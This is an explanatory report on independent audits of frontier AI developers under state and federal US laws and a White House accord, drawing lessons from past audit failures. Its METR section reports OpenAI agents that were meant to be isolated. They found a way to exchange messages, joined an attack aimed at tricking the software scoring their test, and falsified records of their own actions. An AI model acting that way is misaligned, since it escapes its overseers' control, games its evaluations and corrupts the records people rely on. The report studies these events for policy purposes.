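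The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing laws based on this approach, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the laws let them design their own safeguards but require them to disclose evidence that government bodies can verify.

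### California and New York

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027) both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither law requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but they decide how much outside assessment to promise.

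New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement. It was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Without an audit, officials mostly see what developers choose to publish. If a company falsely claims to have run a safety test, the state may find out only from a whistleblower or after an accident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that California may therefore be able to enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases.

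### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

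The framework concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
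- evading the control of its developer or user

The audit would therefore not help the bookkeeper from the earlier examples, even if the hospital's hiring tool ran on a frontier model.

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its decisions to release a model, its use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The Act does not set a minimum standard for any of these.

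The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public report could appear well after January 2028.

The developer chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

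Besides the framework, the audit covers the transparency reports that accompany new models, the summaries of internal risks that the developer sends to the state, usually every three months, and the truth of the developer's statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a different section of the Act, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time.

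The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality terms. The Act does not specify whether "materials" includes the model itself.

The auditor's report must contain:

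- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

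The Act does not define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same lapse.

### Who reads the report, and what can follow

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where possible, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

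The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. They may request access to the report, but the Act again allows the developer to redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some. However, the Act does not expressly entitle officials to an unredacted report, and the Attorney General might have to demand one during an investigation or a lawsuit.

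Unlike platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, the developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or publish a response. A bad report is not itself an offence, but the conduct it describes may be. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

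### When a developer keeps weak promises

Suppose two developers test their new models on the same 100 tasks, which measure how much a model could help someone plan a biological attack. In its framework, Developer A promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 60 or more tasks. Developer B sets its limit at 20 and also promises a test by outside experts before release.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
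|---|---|---|
| Limit in the framework | 60 tasks | 20 tasks |
| New model's score | 55 | 25 |
| What the developer does | Releases it without extra safeguards | Adds safeguards but skips the outside test |
| Likely audit finding | Substantial compliance | Material deviation |
| Possible penalty | None | Up to $1 million |

A's auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, that the score was 55 and that the right executive approved the release. If all three are true, the auditor should report substantial compliance. Yet on this measure A's model is the more dangerous one, because it is more capable and has fewer safeguards.

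The Act does not forbid the auditor from adding that 60 is a lenient limit. But the Act requires only recommendations on compliance, A is paying for the audit, and nobody has to act on the remark. The auditor could report a deviation from the Act if A's framework left out one of the ten subjects, but not if it described a poor approach to one, because that still counts as a description of an approach.

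Developer A can also change its limit. If the model had scored 65, A could have raised the limit to 70 before release and then had 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The auditor could check that A published them on time, and outsiders could criticise the change, but the release could still comply.

Vague promises are even harder to audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives an example from existing frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company that never consults an outside expert has not broken that promise. The Act penalises broken promises, which gives developers a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

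Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, acknowledges this limit. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he says a company can do everything in its framework and have an evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outsiders to evaluate a model's risks directly and judge when it is ready for release.

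An audit of A would still be useful. Anyone can compare the two frameworks and see that A's limit is three times B's, unless a company has redacted its number. The audit would give them reason to believe that A really scored 55. Customers, journalists and legislators could then argue about whether a limit of 60 is acceptable without first having to establish whether A reported its score truthfully.

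A bill in the New York State Senate (2026), S10373, would close some of these gaps by adding a yearly outside check to the RAISE Act. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May. A verifier would report whether a developer had followed its framework and where the framework needed more clarity or detail. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk contradicted the findings. The verifier, not the developer, would publish a summary of the report, and state officials could inspect the unredacted version on request. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the state.

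S10373 would expose a vague framework, but it would not require a strict one. Developer A would still pass.

### Is the audit premature?

Dougherty reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but several trade associations did not. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress called the audit requirement premature because certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards did not yet exist.

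Lawyers who advise developers also expect auditors to be scarce at first. Latham & Watkins note that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The developer must pay the auditor and a share of the state's costs of administering the law. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Act is weak evidence that a smaller company could easily bear those costs.

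The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will create demand for them. It adds that the audit is modest, because the auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises and does not have to decide whether a model is safe.

That reply is convincing for specific promises. An auditor can establish whether Developer B commissioned its outside test without any new science. The reply is less convincing for a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, where TechNet's worry about subjective judgments is reasonable. Developers can reduce this problem by writing measurable commitments, but breaches of those are easier to prove.

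A lack of methods is a bigger obstacle to audits of actual risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

Singer and colleagues write that early choices will shape California's system for years, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail also matters in Illinois, because an auditor can check a developer against stated thresholds. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs more capacity for outside evaluation. Two contributors to the report have since joined AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, went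 to OpenAI.

California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for outside assessors and auditors. Miller (2026), in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*, reports that industry lobbyists plan to seek amendments to the Illinois law before it takes effect.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

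1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

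Developer A would pass the Illinois audit if it followed its framework. Under the accord's third layer, an auditor should also check whether the developer's monitoring detects dangerous behaviour. This check could be more useful than the Illinois one if the auditor has good tests and enough access. However, the company still designs the controls, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings.

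The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six signatories agreed on the first deadlines. The White House's list names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

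| What each company will do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance with the accord | January 2027 |

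The companies have promised to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will check. An early start could let auditors point out weak standards while the companies are still writing them. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date for the auditors to finish. The last pledge is weaker still, because the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

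A company probably couldn't use the accord to satisfy Illinois law. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if that document requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed making outside checks a federal requirement in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft called for licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check both whether a developer complied with the law and whether its safety measures were adequate. It called for reviews of large developers twice a year and a liability shield for the assessors, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

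The draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that clause, as King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, reports in an article supporting the later bill.

That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It separates the check on compliance from the check on adequacy and assigns them by size, measured over the previous 36 months:

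| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

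If Developer A were very large, an IVO would have to assess whether a limit of 60 tasks was good enough. A developer that was merely large would face only a compliance audit, but its framework would still have to meet federal minimum requirements, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write. Those requirements could rule out some weak frameworks without an IVO.

The IVO tests whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The bill gives no formula, but on one reading a model passes if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. If *B* is $100 billion and *L* is $1 trillion, the model passes at any probability below 10%. Two assessors who put the probability at 2% and 15% would therefore reach opposite decisions,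 and there is no settled method for determining which estimate is right. A sufficiently profitable model could also pass despite a considerable risk.

The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary every six months, according to King. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, initially for up to 45 days. Breaking the audit or assessment rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day, so a continuing breach could cost far more than in Illinois.

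Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, praises the bill's flexibility in setting one public standard and letting competing assessors improve their methods. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

King also points out that a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research laboratory could spend well over $10 billion and avoid an IVO because it had not yet sold anything. With no revenue, it would also escape the compliance audit, both under this bill and in Illinois. King would make either threshold sufficient. He also wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the computing threshold, not just raise it as the bill allows, in case developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

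The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI. King describes the clause as applying to new state rules, but Trahan's summary says it is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If her office is right, the federal audit would replace the one in Illinois, perhaps before Illinois had received any reports. Federal audits would have to begin within a year of enactment, so if the bill passed in early 2027, they would start at about the time Illinois plans to begin its own.

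OpenAI and Anthropic both want national standards. The FRONTIER Act had not advanced by September 2026, according to MLex (2026), and LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

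## Who the auditors are, who pays them and who checks them

The Illinois law and the White House accord let developers choose and pay their own auditors, and New York City's hiring law lets employers do the same. Illinois and New York City forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the company they audit, but the fee still gives auditors a reason to keep the client happy. An auditor who reports serious failings may lose the work to a more lenient competitor.

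Suppose an auditor earns $50,000 a year from the hospital in the earlier examples and expects to keep the work for four more years. Those future fees (*V*) are worth $200,000. If an honest but damaging report makes the hospital 50 percentage points more likely to switch auditors (*q*), it costs the auditor an average of *q* × *V*, or $100,000. If the auditor softens the report instead, there may be a 2% chance (*p*) of being found out and losing $1 million (*L*) in penalties and reputation. The average cost of softening the report is then *p* × *L*, or $20,000.

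An auditor who cared only about money would soften a report whenever the expected loss from being caught was less than the expected loss from angering the client. Regulators can make auditors less likely to lose business over an honest report by taking the choice of auditor away from the company. They can also make auditors more likely to be caught by checking their work, or make the penalties heavier.

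### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the existing system in 2009 and 2010. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

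- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

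The factories with reformed audits also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs most. Gujarat later made random assignment part of its regular scheme.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also involved measurements that a second engineer could repeat. An impact ratio can be checked the same way, since a second auditor with the same hiring records should get the same number. Repeat checks would be much less useful for a judgment that a developer's safeguards are "appropriate", because two honest auditors might disagree.

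### Enron, breast implants and Facebook

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit and requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. The Act also created an audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. A levy on listed companies and brokers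 pays for most of the regulator's work, but each company still pays its own auditor.

Inspections seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because some countries refused to allow inspections on their territory. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. Still, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

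Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for PIP's quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined PIP's purchasing records, which might have shown how little approved gel the company was buying. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

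The EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability, and the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in 2021. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation added a duty to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not have been enough, because even a certifier with no stake in PIP could have missed the fraud by looking only at what the company had prepared.

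Facebook's privacy audits are closer to the audits that AI developers will face. In a settlement completed in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed the data of tens of millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

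The early assessments relied heavily on what Facebook's managers said about their own controls. A new FTC order in 2019, which came with a $5 billion penalty, required assessors to gather facts and run tests themselves. It also let the FTC remove an assessor and prohibited Facebook from misleading one. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Facebook was still paying for the assessments, so better evidence and a regulator with power over the appointment can help without changing who pays.

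### Ways to choose and pay auditors

Legislators have several options, which they can combine:

| Arrangement | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses, and discloses fees and conflicts | Readers can judge how independent the auditor is | The auditor still depends on the client |
| The state licenses auditors | Unqualified firms cannot enter, and dishonest ones can lose their licence | The state needs a sound test of competence, and fewer firms can do the work |
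| A regulator assigns auditors at random | A company cannot reward a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | There must be several suitable auditors, and each has to learn how the company works |
| A pooled fund pays | The auditor does not bill the company it examines | Someone must collect the money and choose the auditors |
| Government staff do the audit | The auditor has no client to lose | Taxpayers or a levy must cover scarce, expensive experts, and politicians may interfere |
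| People harmed can sue the auditor | Careless work becomes more expensive | Fees rise, and auditors may avoid giving clear opinions |

Disclosure is the cheapest option, but in the hospital example it would not change *q*, because the hospital could still dismiss the auditor. Licensing would not change *q* either. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about the White House accord, Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from an accreditation rule, but the accord does leave that question open. The PCAOB's record suggests that a licence is worth more if someone regularly inspects the licensed firms.

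Several proposals would pay evaluators from pooled funds. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes one body to accredit and fund them. It argues that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. That is a slight exaggeration, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests leading models. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a similar fund because many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the developers they assess.

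Anthropic has also suggested pooled or government funding. Its proposed federal law would let evaluators publish their concerns about a developer as long as they kept confidential information secret (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

A fund works best if developers must pay into it. If they can stop contributing, the largest contributor can threaten to leave after a bad report, which brings back the conflict of interest. The levy that supports the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a useful precedent because listed companies must pay it.

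Holding auditors liable has had less predictable results. An injured person may struggle to prove that a better audit would have prevented the harm. Fear of lawsuits can also make auditors say less, and Albert suspects this happened in the audits of large platforms.

Random assignment and repeat checks look like the best combination for hiring audits, because many firms can calculate an impact ratio and a second firm can verify it. Too few organisations can assess frontier models for random assignment to work well, so a compulsory fund would be more practical there, with a regulator that approves the assessor and can remove it.

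### California's two laws

In September 2026, California chose light licensing and disclosure rules and let audited companies keep paying their auditors. SB 813 creates a special status for expert assessors, and AB 1405 sets rules for everyone who sells a certain kind of audit.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as IVOs. By January 2028 it must publish application requirements, criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, so the first designations could come after that date. Applicants must demonstrate their competence and submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

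No company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

Early versions of the bill offered developers a strong reason to take part. The first gave them a defence against liability if a certified AI system injured someone. An amendment replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove. The legislature later dropped the presumption. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

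Removing the presumption made the voluntary scheme less attractive to companies, but it was sensible. A developer that picks its own certifier and gains legal protection from the certificate has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people" and could overlook the main sources of risk or the harms that affect people most. The article cites New York City's hiring law as a mandate that was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

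The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for many industries. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will consult working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives the agency more technical advice, but it also leaves IVOs to propose their own methods, and the state will have to notice if some are too easy to satisfy.

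AB 1405 is stricter in one respect, because from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering with the agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. Registration does not require an exam, but an auditor must list any certifications it holds, describe its procedures and explain the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The agency will publish this information, except for trade secrets.

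The main conduct rules are easiest to see in an example. Suppose the hospital is in California and needs a covered audit of its hiring tool:

- A firm that designed the hospital's procedure for testing the tool cannot audit that procedure.
- An analyst who left the hospital eight months ago cannot join the audit if she had a major role in running the tool there.
- No one on the audit team can discuss a job with the hospital until their part in the audit is over.
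- The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important records or access that the auditor lacked.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply for one the next day. This change weakens the law, because an auditor who hopes for such a job may be reluctant to criticise a future employer.

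Licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards instead of the new conduct rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This exemption avoids two overlapping sets of rules, but it will be fair only if the accountancy board can recognise a poor AI audit.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. The law does not require routine inspections or repeat checks, so *p*, the chance of being caught, depends mainly on complaints. The public will have trouble spotting a bad audit because the auditor gives its report to the audited company and does not have to publish it. The auditor's employees are better placed to notice, and the law protects them if they report a violation. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the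 agency's estimate that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under a 2025 version of the bill.

California has so far created rules for auditors but little work for them. The Assembly committee reported in July 2026 that the state had never enacted a law requiring an independent audit of an AI system, despite repeated attempts. Legislators had removed audit clauses from SB 53 and a companion chatbot bill before passing both bills.

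Virginia went less far. An earlier version of *House Bill No. 797* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have had the state's information technology agency license independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted version, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), only orders a study of whether an IVO framework is feasible, what it would cost and whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme. The report was due on 1 November 2026.

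### METR's investigation of OpenAI

An assessor can depend on a company without charging it a fee, as an investigation in 2026 shows. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study how its own AI agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

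The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at getting information that would help them trick the software scoring their test. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.

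OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's separate report. These limits were clear to readers, but that scope left out much of what a regulator would want to know.

Within that scope, the investigators had unusually good access. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers.

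At first, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR described the gaps in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and provided almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, it estimated that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this technique to check whether a company has given them complete records.

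OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR kept the right to state whether important information was missing, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. That right is a good protection for readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgment.

METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. It could not keep the credits as income, but it could not have finished the work in the time available without them or another source of computing power. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol made mistakes and that its output often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had misled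 the team.

*California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, links these credits to SB 813. The law requires the agency to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgment, but does not mention free computing. The agency could close this gap by requiring IVOs to disclose any free computing they receive and its value.

The need for future access may be a bigger conflict of interest than the credits. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and it says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR was right to disclose this, but it means that *q* can be high even when the developer doesn't pay the auditor.

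Some assessors risk less than others by criticising developers. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood writes that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the organisation. A legal right of access would protect assessors that depend more on those relationships, because a developer could not shut them out for criticising it.

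### Are there enough auditors?

The United States was short of qualified auditors before it had any audit mandate for frontier developers. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the federal technology agency NTIA, found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI development. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the current system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Those groups have an interest in delaying audits, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading developers, also describes outside assessment of frontier models as "relatively nascent".

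The UK government attributes about £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024 to Britain's AI assurance market, or about £1.9 million per company. These figures seem hard to reconcile with the descriptions above, but "assurance" covers a wide range of services, and the total does not show how many of these companies could assess a frontier model or would qualify as independent.

The shortage of auditors also depends on the kind of audit. A law like New York City's could require thousands of audits, but each needs only a competent statistician with access to the right records. Auditors in New York still disagreed about basic parts of the calculation, so common standards and training would help more than additional firms. Illinois's law will apply to only a few developers at first, so a few good teams might be enough. Such teams are hard to build because many people with the necessary experience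 work for the developers.

Conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage worse. An engineer who leaves a developer may understand its systems better than any outsider, but AB 1405 bars her from auditing her former area of work for a year. That restriction seems reasonable, since she could work on audits of other companies in the meantime.

AI tools can reduce the number of people an audit needs. METR says it could not have done its investigation in the time available without AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). But the investigators struggled to check the agents' work, which came to more than a thousand pages. An audit team could reduce the risk of missing errors by repeating the analysis with another developer's model and having people examine the points where the two models disagree.

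## What auditors can see and what their tests can show

Even independent auditors can judge only what a company lets them examine. METR, for example, could study what OpenAI's agents had done but could not run the main model to test how it would behave in other situations. The strength of an auditor's conclusion also depends on how many tests the auditor runs and how closely those tests resemble real use.

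### What each kind of access allows

Auditors may receive four broad kinds of access, often in combination. Suppose a developer states that its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon:

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question the auditor can answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot as customers use it, with its filters and usage limits | Does it refuse a plainly dangerous request today? | Did the model refuse, or did a separate filter block the request? |
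| Black-box access with logs or fewer filters | Versions without some filters, often with the model's written reasoning | What would the model do if the filters failed? | Could a little retraining bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove? |
| White-box access | The model's parameters and internal computations, and the ability to retrain it | Could retraining bring the ability back? | Did managers know this when they approved the release? |
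| Documents, training data and staff | Internal test results, source code, data, decision records and interviews | What did managers know? | Does the running system behave as the documents describe? |

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives auditors some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full argument for giving auditors more than black-box access. At the time, most publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had been black-box. A system accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use that to search for failures,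 which is usually faster than trial and error.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate another advantage of white-box access. To test whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics, a black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies. But even if the replies match in a hundred such pairs, they could differ in the next. A white-box auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics.

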